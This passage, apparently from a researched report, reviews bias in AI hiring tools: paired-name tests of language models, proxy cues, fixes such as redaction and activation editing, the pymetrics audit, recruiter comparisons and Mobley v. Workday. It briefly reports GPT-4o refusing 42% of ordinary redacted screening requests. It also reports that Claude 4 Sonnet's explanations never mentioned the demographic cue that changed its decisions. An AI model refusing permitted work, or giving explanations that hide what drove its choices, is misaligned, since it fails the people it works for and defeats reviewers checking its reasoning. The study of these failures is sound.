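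Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points overall. Gao and colleagues cite a gap of 1.6 points from the same experiment, based on comparing applications to the same employer for the same occupation. Either figure can serve as a baseline for judging software, since a model that shows a small gap might still be an improvement on the people it replaces.

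### Language models in the recruiter's place

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. An employer can give it a job posting and a résumé and ask for a decision, without training anything on its own hiring records. This avoids the problem Amazon created by training its tool on ten years of résumés, but the model still retains associations from its training text and the effects of later training, often called alignment, in which developers reward the kinds of answers they want.

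Gao and colleagues tested fourteen language models with a design close to that of Kline, Rose and Walters. They built four pairs of candidate profiles for each of about 6,000 real postings for entry-level jobs, or 24,024 pairs per model. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. The model answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

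Only the pairs in which the two names received different answers affect the result. If b is the number of pairs where only the White-coded name got a yes, c the number where only the Black-coded name did, and n the number of all pairs, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n}.$$

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, so the gap was 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-coded names. If the names had made no difference, the 1,396 disagreements would almost never have split this unevenly by chance.

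None of the thirteen later models favoured White-coded names to a statistically significant degree. Seven clearly favoured Black-coded names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points. Two more, Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, also favoured Black-coded names by about 0.4 points, but those results were no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing fourteen models. The remaining four showed no clear gap.

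The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the twelve later models tested on gender favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two showed no gap.

The net gap can understate how often a name changes a decision. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the largest gap in favour of Black-coded names, 3.01 points. It gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but most of those differences cancelled out. An applicant's name could therefore have affected their chances with an employer using that model, whichever group the name suggested.

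A gap in percentage points also means little without the callback rate. If a model calls back 50% of White-coded candidates, a 2.12-point gap gives an impact ratio of 0.96. If it calls back 5%, the same gap gives 0.58. The study's comparison with the 1.6-point human gap is therefore loose. The claim that bias has reversed across model generations also depends on a single model from before 2024. Gao and colleagues suspect that alignment training caused the change, which fits their results, but they did not test it.

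Keita and colleagues appear to have reached the opposite conclusion about gender. They took 2,484 anonymised résumés from a public collection and made twelve versions of each, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The work history, education and skills stayed the same. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and several others that were already old by 2026, estimated a salary for each version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training.

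The male versions received higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences by race were much less consistent. Under the ordinary-recruiter role, none of the racial contrasts were significant for Llama, while 19 out of 30 were significant for GPT-3.5.

The versions differed in wording as well as names. A man might be "technical" and a "technical lead", while the matching woman was "understanding" and a "people manager". To separate the two effects, Keita and colleagues mixed the cues in 300 of the résumés, so that some had a male header (the line with the name, title (Mr., Mrs. or Ms.) and pronouns) with female-coded wording and others had the reverse. For DeepSeek in the ordinary-recruiter role, a male header added 1.47% to the estimated salary and male-coded wording added 1.03%, for a total gap of 2.50%.

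The wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations tested. The header had a clear effect in only four of them, where it accounted for between about a third and three-fifths of the gap. For GPT-4o-mini, the male header made no clear difference in either role. The effect of wording resembles what happened with "executed" and "captured" at Amazon. A phrase such as "technical lead" may describe real experience, so a recruiter could defend paying attention to it more easily than to the header.

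A Japanese study found a gap in favour of women. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and tested each under twelve male and twelve female first names. Five language models scored the candidates from 1 to 10. Female names scored 0.162 points higher on average, although the gap was not statistically significant for one model, Llama 3.3 70B. The models also rated women higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, even though women hold only about 11% of managerial jobs in Japan.

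*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, comparing surnames associated with constitutionally protected castes and tribes to other surnames. It found no significant overall effect of names, but individual scores still varied a lot. For one résumé, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 out of 100 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. For another, Nemotron-3-Ultra gave "Sneha Yadav" 78 and "Sneha Jha" 55, also a 23-point difference, but in favour of the surname from a disadvantaged group. Such differences can cancel out in group averages and still make the result arbitrary for an individual applicant.

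### Why the results disagree

| Test | What differed | What the model returned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2023 model | Name | Yes or no | 2.12 points towards White-coded names; 1.92 towards men |
| Gao and colleagues, later models | Name | Yes or no | Between no clear gap and 3.01 points towards Black-coded names; between no clear gap and 5.80 towards women |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, title, pronouns and descriptive wording | Salary estimate | 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men |
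| Hoffstedde and colleagues | First name | Score from 1 to 10 | 0.162 points higher for women |
| Roy and colleagues | Name | Score from 0 to 100 and shortlisting | No significant overall difference |

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers asked the models to produce. DeepSeek models, for example, gave women more callbacks in the test by Gao and colleagues and higher scores in the Japanese study, but in the study by Keita and colleagues they gave lower salary estimates to candidates with female headers. This may be because a model asked about salary predicts what the market pays, and the market pays women less. A model could rate a woman as the better candidate and still predict lower pay for her. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it's right, employers that use models to suggest pay offers should worry about a different bias from employers that use them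 to shortlist.

A yes-or-no answer can also miss differences that a score would reveal. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, and the average score from the model MiniMax-M3 fell from 72.0 to 59.5. But when they asked the same model only whether to shortlist the candidate, the answer was yes every time for both versions. If a model's answers hardly change when qualifications are missing, the fact that they don't change with the candidate's name is weak evidence that the model treats names equally.

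When a model chooses between two candidates, the order in which they are presented can affect its choice. Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger of two résumés 58% more often when it came second, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often. Both models picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. If a test always put the male candidate second, researchers could easily mistake this order effect for a preference for men, so they need to run each comparison in both orders.

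The prompt can also change the size of the gap. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that the same models could show almost no racial gap or a gap of several points, depending on whether the prompt included a description of the company. When Keita and colleagues gave models the whole résumé but told them to base the salary "on the name only", the gender gap widened in eight of the ten combinations. That instruction may simply have encouraged the models to use the name, so the result is best treated as a stress test.

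Some of the older results are partly explained by the age and type of the model. In a 2024 test by University of Washington researchers Wilson and Caliskan, three models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time, according to the university's summary. Those were embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. The percentages measure how often a preference appeared, so they can't be compared with a 2-point gap in callbacks.

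When researchers have asked recent chat models for a decision or a score, they have so far mostly found no gap or a small one in favour of women and Black candidates. These results are a poor guide to any particular product, because a vendor may use an older model, an embedding model or a prompt that nobody outside the company has seen.

Even a perfect paired test measures only how a model responds to a cue. Names suggest income, education and nationality as well as race, and a cue may not suggest the group the researchers intended. When Keita and colleagues asked four models which group each version suggested, the answers matched the intended group for only 8% of the White versions, mostly because the models answered that they couldn't tell.

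The test also holds qualifications equal, so it can't reveal gaps that come from other differences between real applicants, such as experience. Measuring those gaps requires data on real applicants, such as the pymetrics records.

### Résumés without names

The simplest response to software that treats résumés differently by name is to delete the name. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested how much this hides a candidate's ethnicity and gender. They generated 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, then added a short section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Each résumé had 40 versions of this section, covering four ethnic groups and two genders. One version might mention Mandarin and building computers, another Tamil and classical Indian dance.

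The models could identify the groups almost perfectly. Their F1 scores, which combine precision with the true positive rate and have a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. The models identified ethnicity mainly from the languages listed. When the researchers removed these, Gemini 3 Flash's F1 score fell from 0.972 to 0.130. For gender, the models relied more on hobbies and activities.

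The cues also affected decisions. Across 18 models, the results favoured details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, although the jobs required none of the languages or hobbies. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce the differences, and sometimes increased them. Tan and colleagues chose stereotyped details, so their résumés probably reveal more about ethnicity and gender than most real ones do. Still, deleting names removes only the most obvious cue if the employer leaves the hobbies section in.

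In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) addressed the other limitation of paired tests, which is that they make all applicants equally qualified. They built 60,884 synthetic résumés for five occupations from American population statistics, so that education and years of experience differed between groups roughly as they do among real workers. The résumés didn't state gender or race, but they included names and home states. Eight language models, four of which read the résumés as images, scored them from 0 to 100.

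The researchers then divided the effect of gender or race on the score into three parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies.

Here the qualifications are education and experience, and the proxies are name and state. Suppose a model gives women's résumés an average score of 60. The average would be 63 if those résumés had men's typical qualifications, 61 if they had men's names and states instead, and 66 if they had both. Changing the qualifications adds 3 points if it happens before the proxies change and 5 if it happens after, so the effect through qualifications is the average, 4. In the same way, the effect through proxies is the average of 1 and 3, or 2. Together they account for the 6-point total, leaving no direct effect.

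Yu and colleagues examined 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute. In 53 of them, significant effects ran through both qualifications and proxies. Only qualifications mattered in six, and only proxies in another six. In six more, the direct effect and the other effects roughly cancelled out, so an auditor who looked only at average scores would have found nothing wrong.

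They also found a significant direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations in which the résumé had no photo. They interpret this as the model inferring a person's group from the rest of the résumé and then using it. But if the résumé doesn't state the group, the model has to infer it from something else on the page, most obviously the name. The method merges categories of variables that have very many of them to get stable estimates, so some of the "direct" effect may come from information in names that was lost in the merging.

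The results also depend on which inputs count as qualifications, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge is partly a legal and moral judgement. They count years of experience as a qualification, but anyone who considers a career gap a proxy for sex would object. They have not yet tested their method on a model with a known, deliberately added bias, which would show whether it gives the right answer.

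### Instructions, redaction and edits inside the model

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Earlier studies had found that this worked, and Karvonen and Marks confirmed it under similar conditions. When they added any of four anti-bias instructions to a simple prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was close to zero.

They then made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, and in some runs by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The same instructions no longer worked. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from about 2 percentage points to 11, and the largest gaps reached 12. These gaps all favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the diversity language from the company description made little difference, so the models were not simply following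 the employer's stated values.

Three commercial models, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no with Meta's company description in the prompt. The gap disappeared when the models reasoned in writing first, but returned when the prompt also included a requirement for a very selective process. An employer could therefore find no bias when testing a prompt, then unknowingly create a gap by adding one sentence about standards. Hoffstedde and colleagues also found that an instruction to ignore name and gender had no significant effect in Japanese, though they tried only one wording.

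Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. The model's reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases, so reading its explanations would not have revealed the bias.

Automatic redaction worked better in the Japanese study, where a filter removed every name and the gap between men and women almost vanished. But the name was the only difference between the two versions, so removing it made them identical and the gap had to vanish. The test therefore doesn't show what redaction would do for real résumés, which contain other cues. Redaction also created a practical problem, because GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests when a placeholder replaced the name.

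Karvonen and Marks tried a remedy that works inside the model. Each layer of a language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers collected activations for texts with White-coded names and texts with Black-coded names, and averaged each set. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u along which the model represents race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

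The edit moves every résumé to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. If v is the original list of activations, b the midpoint and ⟨v, u⟩ the position of v along the direction, the edited version is

$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u.$$

For example, if the White-coded average were at 6 and the Black-coded average at 2, every résumé would end up at 4, and the rest of the representation would stay the same. This resembles Pope and Sydnor's method of entering the same value of "group" for every applicant, but needs no retraining.

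The edit cut the gaps in four models, usually to below 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. It also reduced the models' preference for applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The researchers had found the race direction using applicants' names alone, so this suggests that the models represent several cues to race in a similar way.

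Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by 0.10 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.48 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma-3 12B. The average acceptance rate in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8%.

Of the remedies tested here, this one has the best evidence, but many employers can't use it because it requires access to a model's internal numbers, which companies that sell access to closed models don't normally provide. Karvonen and Marks tested it only for Black and White candidates and for men and women, mostly without detailed job descriptions. They measured whether the gap shrank, but not whether employers would make better hires. If a model penalises career breaks for everyone, as in the earlier example, making it blind to sex would leave that penalty in place.

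### People who follow a biased recommendation

Employers often offer human review as a safeguard. Amazon's recruiters never relied solely on the tool's rankings, according to Dastin's sources. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey which found that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. The paper's experiment, at the University of Washington and Indiana University, tested whether human reviewers correct biased recommendations.

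The 528 participants completed 1,526 hiring exercises covering 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each exercise, they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. The study compared equally qualified White men with Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The résumés signalled race through names and membership of student and cultural groups. Each participant was assigned one exercise without recommendations and three with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system.

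The researchers had written those suggestions to control how biased they were. Neutral suggestions included equal numbers of White and non-White candidates. Moderately biased ones followed the preferences of real embedding models, or reversed them. In the comparison of White and Black candidates for high-status jobs, for example, 83.5% of the recommendations favoured White candidates in one condition and 16.5% in the other. Severely biased suggestions always favoured one group.

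Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, people chose White and non-White candidates at about the same rate. With biased recommendations, their choices followed the software closely, whichever group it favoured. When the bias was severe, they chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time. The trade publication HR Dive noted that people's decisions were slightly less biased than the software's.

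This result is less surprising because the candidates were equally qualified. Participants had no strong reason to prefer one, so following the recommendation saved time and had no downside for them. They would probably resist more if the software recommended someone plainly worse. But real shortlists often contain several people who look about equally good, and a small bias in the recommendation could decide between them.

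People's responses varied with their opinion of the recommendations, but not with their experience in hiring or with AI. Under some conditions, even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant followed them. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links social groups with particular ideas, in this case race with status. This made them up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the usual stereotypes.

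## Hiring tests based on games: the pymetrics data

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses recommendations made by pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants using short online games. The data cover about 4.2 million real applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Such data are hard to get. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* notes that companies selling these assessments rarely disclose how they try to remove bias.

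### From games to a recommendation

Pymetrics built 16 games, which have no winners or losers, to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning. An applicant plays 12 or 16 of them, and the software turns the way they play into a list of numbers. Twelve of the games are the same for every position. Pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days, so someone who applies for another job in that time cannot try again.

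To build a model for a job, pymetrics asks the client to have at least 50 employees who currently do that job play the games. The model learns to distinguish these employees from random profiles in pymetrics's database. The label therefore records whether someone plays like the employees this client chose, which may differ from whether they would do the job well.

Each applicant gets a score between 0 and 1, where a score above 0.5 means "recommend" and one below it means "do not recommend". On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Positions received 2,404 applications on average, too many for people to read, so an applicant without a recommendation probably had little chance. Clients used the scores differently, though, and some divided applicants into three or five bands.

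### A fairness limit on the choice of model

In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) said that it "proactively" debiased each of its algorithms. The general technique is to put a limit on group gaps into the search for a model. Ordinary training looks for the model f that makes the fewest errors. Constrained training looks for the fewest errors among models that keep the groups' selection rates close together:

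$$\min_f\ \text{error}(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\min_g s_g(f)}{\max_g s_g(f)} \geq 0.8,$$

where s_g(f) is the share of group g that model f would select. The fraction is the impact ratio of the least-selected group, so the limit is the four-fifths rule.

Suppose a developer has three versions of a model. The first uses every gameplay measure and classifies 72% of people correctly, but its impact ratio is 0.70. The second drops two measures of reaction speed and has an accuracy of 71% and an impact ratio of 0.83. The third drops ten measures and has an accuracy of 65% and an impact ratio of 0.95. Without a limit on the impact ratio, the developer would pick the first version because it is the most accurate. A minimum ratio of 0.8 would lead to the second version, which is one percentage point less accurate, and a minimum of 0.9 would lead to the third, which is seven points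 less accurate. Among versions that meet the minimum, the developer would still pick the most accurate, even if another had a higher impact ratio.

Some methods apply the limit during training. This requires the race and sex of everyone in the training data, which employers may not want to share. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how pymetrics avoids this problem by using that information only to choose between models. The company's data scientists trained models on the chosen employees and a comparison group, without race or sex as inputs. They then ran the models on a separate test group, typically more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their race and sex, with equal numbers from each protected group. They searched for the set of gameplay measures that predicted best with the least bias. If no version passed, the company did not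 release a model.

The test group's impact ratio had to exceed 0.8 at two cut-offs, one that half of people pass and one that only the top 30% pass. For the same gap in scores, a stricter cut-off usually gives a lower ratio. If scores follow a bell curve and one group's average is 0.2 standard deviations below the other's, the ratio is 0.84 at a cut-off that half of the higher-scoring group passes and 0.78 at one that 30% of that group passes.

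The audit took place in the summer of 2020. The company paid for it through a grant to Northeastern University and employed four of the paper's eight authors, but the university team kept control of the methods and results. Wilson and colleagues found that the code did what the company said. They tried to get a biased model past the check by feeding in distorted data about the chosen employees, and failed each time. The software let a data scientist upload an unchecked model, but a second data scientist had to review each one along with a checklist of more than 100 questions.

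The auditors also found that groups played differently. One statistical test showed a significant difference between men and women on 19 of the 64 gameplay measures, and another on 30. Even tiny differences can be significant in a large sample, but the games clearly carry some information about a player's group, although they include no questions about it. The auditors did not examine whether the games predict job performance, or whether released models stayed within the limit when real applicants used them.

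### Pooled results and results by position

Bommasani and colleagues examined real applicants. Here, a position fails for a group if the group's impact ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
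| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions that fail | 75 (8.5%) | 136 (17.6%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Positions that fail after correction for multiple tests | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Every group passes when all positions are pooled. An invented example shows how the pooled figures can hide a gap.

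| | White applicants | Selected | Black applicants | Selected | Black rate / White rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 500 | 250 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Position 2 | 500 | 250 (50%) | 400 | 208 (52%) | 1.04 |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 500 | 238 (47.6%) | 0.95 |

Position 1 fails by a wide margin, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The gap barely affects the pooled figure because only a fifth of the Black applicants applied for that position. The slightly higher rate at position 2 offsets most of the difference, but it doesn't help the people who applied for position 1.

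Pooling can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose one position accepts 70% of applicants from each group and another accepts 30%. If 400 of 500 White applicants apply for the easier position and 400 of 500 Black applicants apply for the harder one, the pooled rates are 62% and 38%, a ratio of 0.61, although each position accepts both groups at the same rate. Both errors disappear when the analyst calculates the ratio for each position. Bommasani and colleagues argue that regulators always intended US guidelines to be applied this way, since they wrote them to judge a single employer's selection for a job. New York City seems to take the opposite approach in Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software, because the city's worked example appears to merge a vendor's data from several employers.

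The correction in the table matters because some of the 772 positions would fail by chance even if no model had a real gap. It requires stronger evidence to flag each position, so that on average no more than about 5% of the flagged positions should be false alarms. It may not fully account for chance, because each comparison uses whichever group had the highest rate at that position, and in a small pool the highest rate is partly due to chance.

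At the 82 positions that still fail for Black applicants, their recommendation rate averages about 29 percentage points below that of the most-selected group. At equal rates, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications to these positions would have received a recommendation. Of the Black applicants in the data, 30.7% applied to at least one such position. These are a tenth of positions but account for a quarter of Black applicants' applications, partly because gaps can reach statistical significance more easily at positions with many applicants.

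Sex made much less difference than race. After correction, 17 positions failed for women and one for men.

About 60% of applicants have no race on record, partly because some employers did not let pymetrics ask. The company told its auditors that over 75% of players answered the question when they saw it, so much of the data is probably missing because of employers' choices rather than applicants'. Bommasani and colleagues could test fewer than half of the 1,746 positions for Black applicants, because they required at least 30 applicants who reported their race. They therefore expect their counts to be too low. They are surely right about the number of people affected, but the percentage of failing positions could be higher or lower among employers that did not collect the data.

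Researchers at pymetrics had earlier studied 60 of the company's models, used on about 400,000 candidates, and concluded that building models to limit disparate impact works. The average impact ratio for Black compared with White candidates was 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would still have been below 0.8, so the two studies may differ more in what they report than in their numbers. The researchers also argued that the games should be compared with the standardised tests that large employers already use, many of which produce wide racial gaps. That comparison is reasonable when deciding whether to adopt the games, but it doesn't help an employer whose own model has a ratio of 0.6.

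Under its data-sharing agreement, pymetrics had 30 days to review the paper but could not veto it. The agreement also allowed pymetrics to have any remedial work described in the paper, but the published version describes none. Another company had bought pymetrics in August 2022.

A failing position is not necessarily unlawful. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, and could not tell whether a less discriminatory alternative was available.

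### Why a model can pass before release and fail afterwards

Nobody has established why these models failed after passing a test designed to prevent such failures. The explanations below are conjecture, though some fit the evidence better than others.

The most plausible explanation is that the applicants differed from the people in the test group, a concern Wilson and colleagues raised in their audit. The test group came from past players across many jobs and countries, matched for language, device and sometimes region, so applicants for a particular finance job in London could easily differ from them. If the gap between two groups' average scores were 0.2 standard deviations in the test group but 0.4 among the actual applicants, the impact ratio at a cut-off that half of the higher-scoring group passes would fall from 0.84 to 0.69. A fairly small change would be enough to make a model that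 only just passed fail. Sharing models between positions may have made this worse, since only 555 models were used for all 1,746 positions, and a model tested for one job may have screened applicants for another.

Small samples of applicants explain some of the failures, since the correction for multiple tests removed 54 of the 136 positions, but they are a poor explanation for the other 82. Small samples may have mattered more in training. A model trained on only 50 employees and 64 gameplay measures can easily learn quirks of those particular people, and some may be more common in one group.

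The client's choice of employees could also matter. If a team's best performers are nearly all White men, a model that looks for similar people may favour White men. But when the auditors tested skewed choices of employees, the check either blocked the model or led to a version that passed. A skewed choice would therefore probably cause a failure only when combined with another problem, such as applicants who differ from the test group.

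Clients could also ask for a different fairness test. One of the seven completed projects that the auditors saw came from a client that had requested extensive changes to the test. The company, pymetrics, also said that it retested models on real applicants and replaced any model that failed. Bommasani and colleagues do not report how often it replaced a model, so the company may have caught some of the failures itself, after the models had screened people.

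### Rejection by every model

Employers that use the same vendor may judge an applicant in similar ways, though people who apply for several jobs usually expect a separate judgement each time. In the pymetrics data, 42 models screened applicants at more than one company, so someone who applied to two companies that shared a model could receive the same score from both. Different models also used the same stored gameplay, and models that give similar weight to it will tend to reject the same people.

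Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. Among those who applied to exactly ten, 4% received none, but this group had only 522 people, so the figure represents about 20 of them. If each position had rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, we would expect roughly 3% of the first group and 0.02% of the second to receive no recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues did this calculation more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate, and found more repeated rejection than independence predicts, whatever the number of applications.

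They then ran the same test on the fictitious applications from Kline, Rose and Walters' experiment. Repeated rejection was about as common there as it would be if each decision were independent. They suggest that the excess of repeated rejections in the pymetrics data may therefore be distinctive of screening by a single vendor.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, so their fictitious applicants had no lasting differences in ability that would lead employers to the same decisions. Real applicants do differ, so employers would often reject the same weak candidates even if they had never shared software. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their lack of data on applicants' quality limits this finding. The shared models and stored gameplay make it likely that the vendor contributed to the excess, but the data can't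 show how much.

Repeated rejection also depends on where people apply. The researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 models, and obtained results for 939 people. Each would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. Since nobody applies to 495 jobs, the researchers also simulated people applying to more positions, drawn from those that shared applicants with the positions they had actually chosen. A person would need 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection by every model below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

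Most people were never in this situation, because 84% applied to just one position that used pymetrics. Someone whose style of play the models score poorly may also be rejected from many jobs without belonging to any protected group, and discrimination law would offer that person little protection.

### Algorithms compared with recruiters

The pymetrics records do not show what the same employers' recruiters would have done. Kline and colleagues' experiment found discrimination against distinctively Black names at about 7% of positions. This figure is not directly comparable with the 10.6% of pymetrics positions that fail for Black applicants, because the experiment's fictitious applicants were equally qualified and the pymetrics applicants may not have been. A fair comparison requires an algorithm and recruiters to judge the same applicants at the same firm.

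Cowgill arranged an experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers, reported in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020). The company trained a model on four years of past applications to predict who would receive an offer. The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and approved the roughly 800 with at least a 10% estimated chance of an offer. The company randomly chose half of these to get an interview automatically, and recruiters screened the other half as usual. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

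Recruiters would have interviewed about half of the candidates the model approved. The rest, whom recruiters would have rejected, were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than candidates whom both the model and the recruiters would have chosen, and 18% more likely to accept. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, as measured crudely by the lines of code they added and deleted.

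The model increased hiring of people without elite degrees, referrals or previous experience. Cowgill writes in the introduction that the gains also extended to women and racial minorities, but the draft's section on differences between groups is empty, so the paper offers little evidence on race or sex.

Cowgill attributes the improvement to recruiters' inconsistency. If they always rejected graduates of unknown colleges, the company would have no record of how such people perform, and a model would learn to reject them too. But recruiters' decisions vary from day to day, and some recruiters let through people whom others would reject. These exceptions give the model evidence that the usual practice is wrong. In Cowgill's theory, a little inconsistency is enough to correct a large bias, but no realistic amount removes bias completely. Inconsistency also may not help if interviewers mark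 the disadvantaged group down too harshly.

The experiment also suggests that a model's weights are not enough to judge its effect on applicants. A model can give inexperience a negative weight and still help inexperienced applicants if the recruiters it replaces penalised inexperience more.

Other field experiments have also favoured AI assessments over unaided people. *A Brave New World of Hiring* found that an AI tool predicted applicants' later success in the job market substantially better than recruiters did. In an experiment reported by Avery, evaluators who saw applicants' AI scores no longer rated women lower than men.

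*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024), a study of another firm, gives reason for caution. It tested two kinds of algorithm on a Fortune 500 company's past applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The sample contained nearly 90,000 applications, according to MIT Sloan, and the company had rejected about 95% of them at the résumé stage. The algorithms never made live decisions.

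| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The standard algorithm picked the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. It tripled the share of interviewees who were hired, but cut the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic by more than half. An employer that looked only at the quality of its hires would have considered it a success.

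The exploring algorithm also scored applicants higher when their estimates were more uncertain. Suppose the model estimates one applicant's chance at 30%, give or take 2 points, and another's at 27%, give or take 10. The standard algorithm ranks the first applicant higher. The exploring algorithm uses the top of each range, 32% and 37%, and ranks the second higher. It deliberately tries uncertain applicants, as Cowgill's inconsistent recruiters did by accident, and uses the results to improve its later estimates for similar people. Groups that the firm has rarely interviewed tend to have the most uncertain estimates, so the algorithm selects more applicants from them, although it has no diversity target.

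The hiring figures for the algorithms are estimates, because nobody knows how applicants whom the firm never interviewed would have done. Li and colleagues inferred their likely outcomes from interviewed applicants with similar résumés. This method works only if recruiters weren't acting on useful information missing from the data. To check this, they compared applicants chosen by strict and lenient screeners, to whom the firm had assigned applications at random. Applicants chosen by strict screeners did no better, which suggests that the screeners weren't using such information.

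Both algorithms still used the firm's hiring decisions as the label, so any bias among its interviewers would remain. But among the few hires for whom the researchers had performance ratings and promotion records, the algorithms' scores matched later success better than a model of the recruiters' choices did.

The main versions of both algorithms used race, ethnicity and gender as inputs, which could expose an employer to a claim of disparate treatment. When Li and colleagues removed these inputs, the exploring algorithm still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

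## Mobley v. Workday and the law on unintended discrimination

A gap in recommendation rates, like those at some pymetrics positions, breaks US law only if the practice behind it is unjustified or avoidable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are trying to hold a software maker responsible for such gaps, instead of the employers that use its software. Workday sells human resources software, including a platform employers use to receive and screen job applications. After almost four years, the two sides are still arguing over who may sue together, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminates.

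### Derek Mobley's rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and holds a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) includes two of his examples. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing there. Unum, an insurer, rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

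Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 and named no employer as a defendant. He alleged that Workday's tools learned from biased data and reflected employers' existing preferences. He argued that the tools could infer his race and age from his résumé, which listed Morehouse and a graduation year of 1995. Some employers also required personality tests, and he said people with depression tend to do worse on them. He also alleged that Workday's tools drew on pymetrics assessments.

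### When a software vendor is an employer's agent

Federal law on job discrimination applies to employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The EEOC then filed a brief supporting him, arguing that software which rejects or advances candidates makes its vendor an employment agency. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes how the agency compared such software to tax software, which counts as a tax preparer under federal rules if it gives more than mechanical help.

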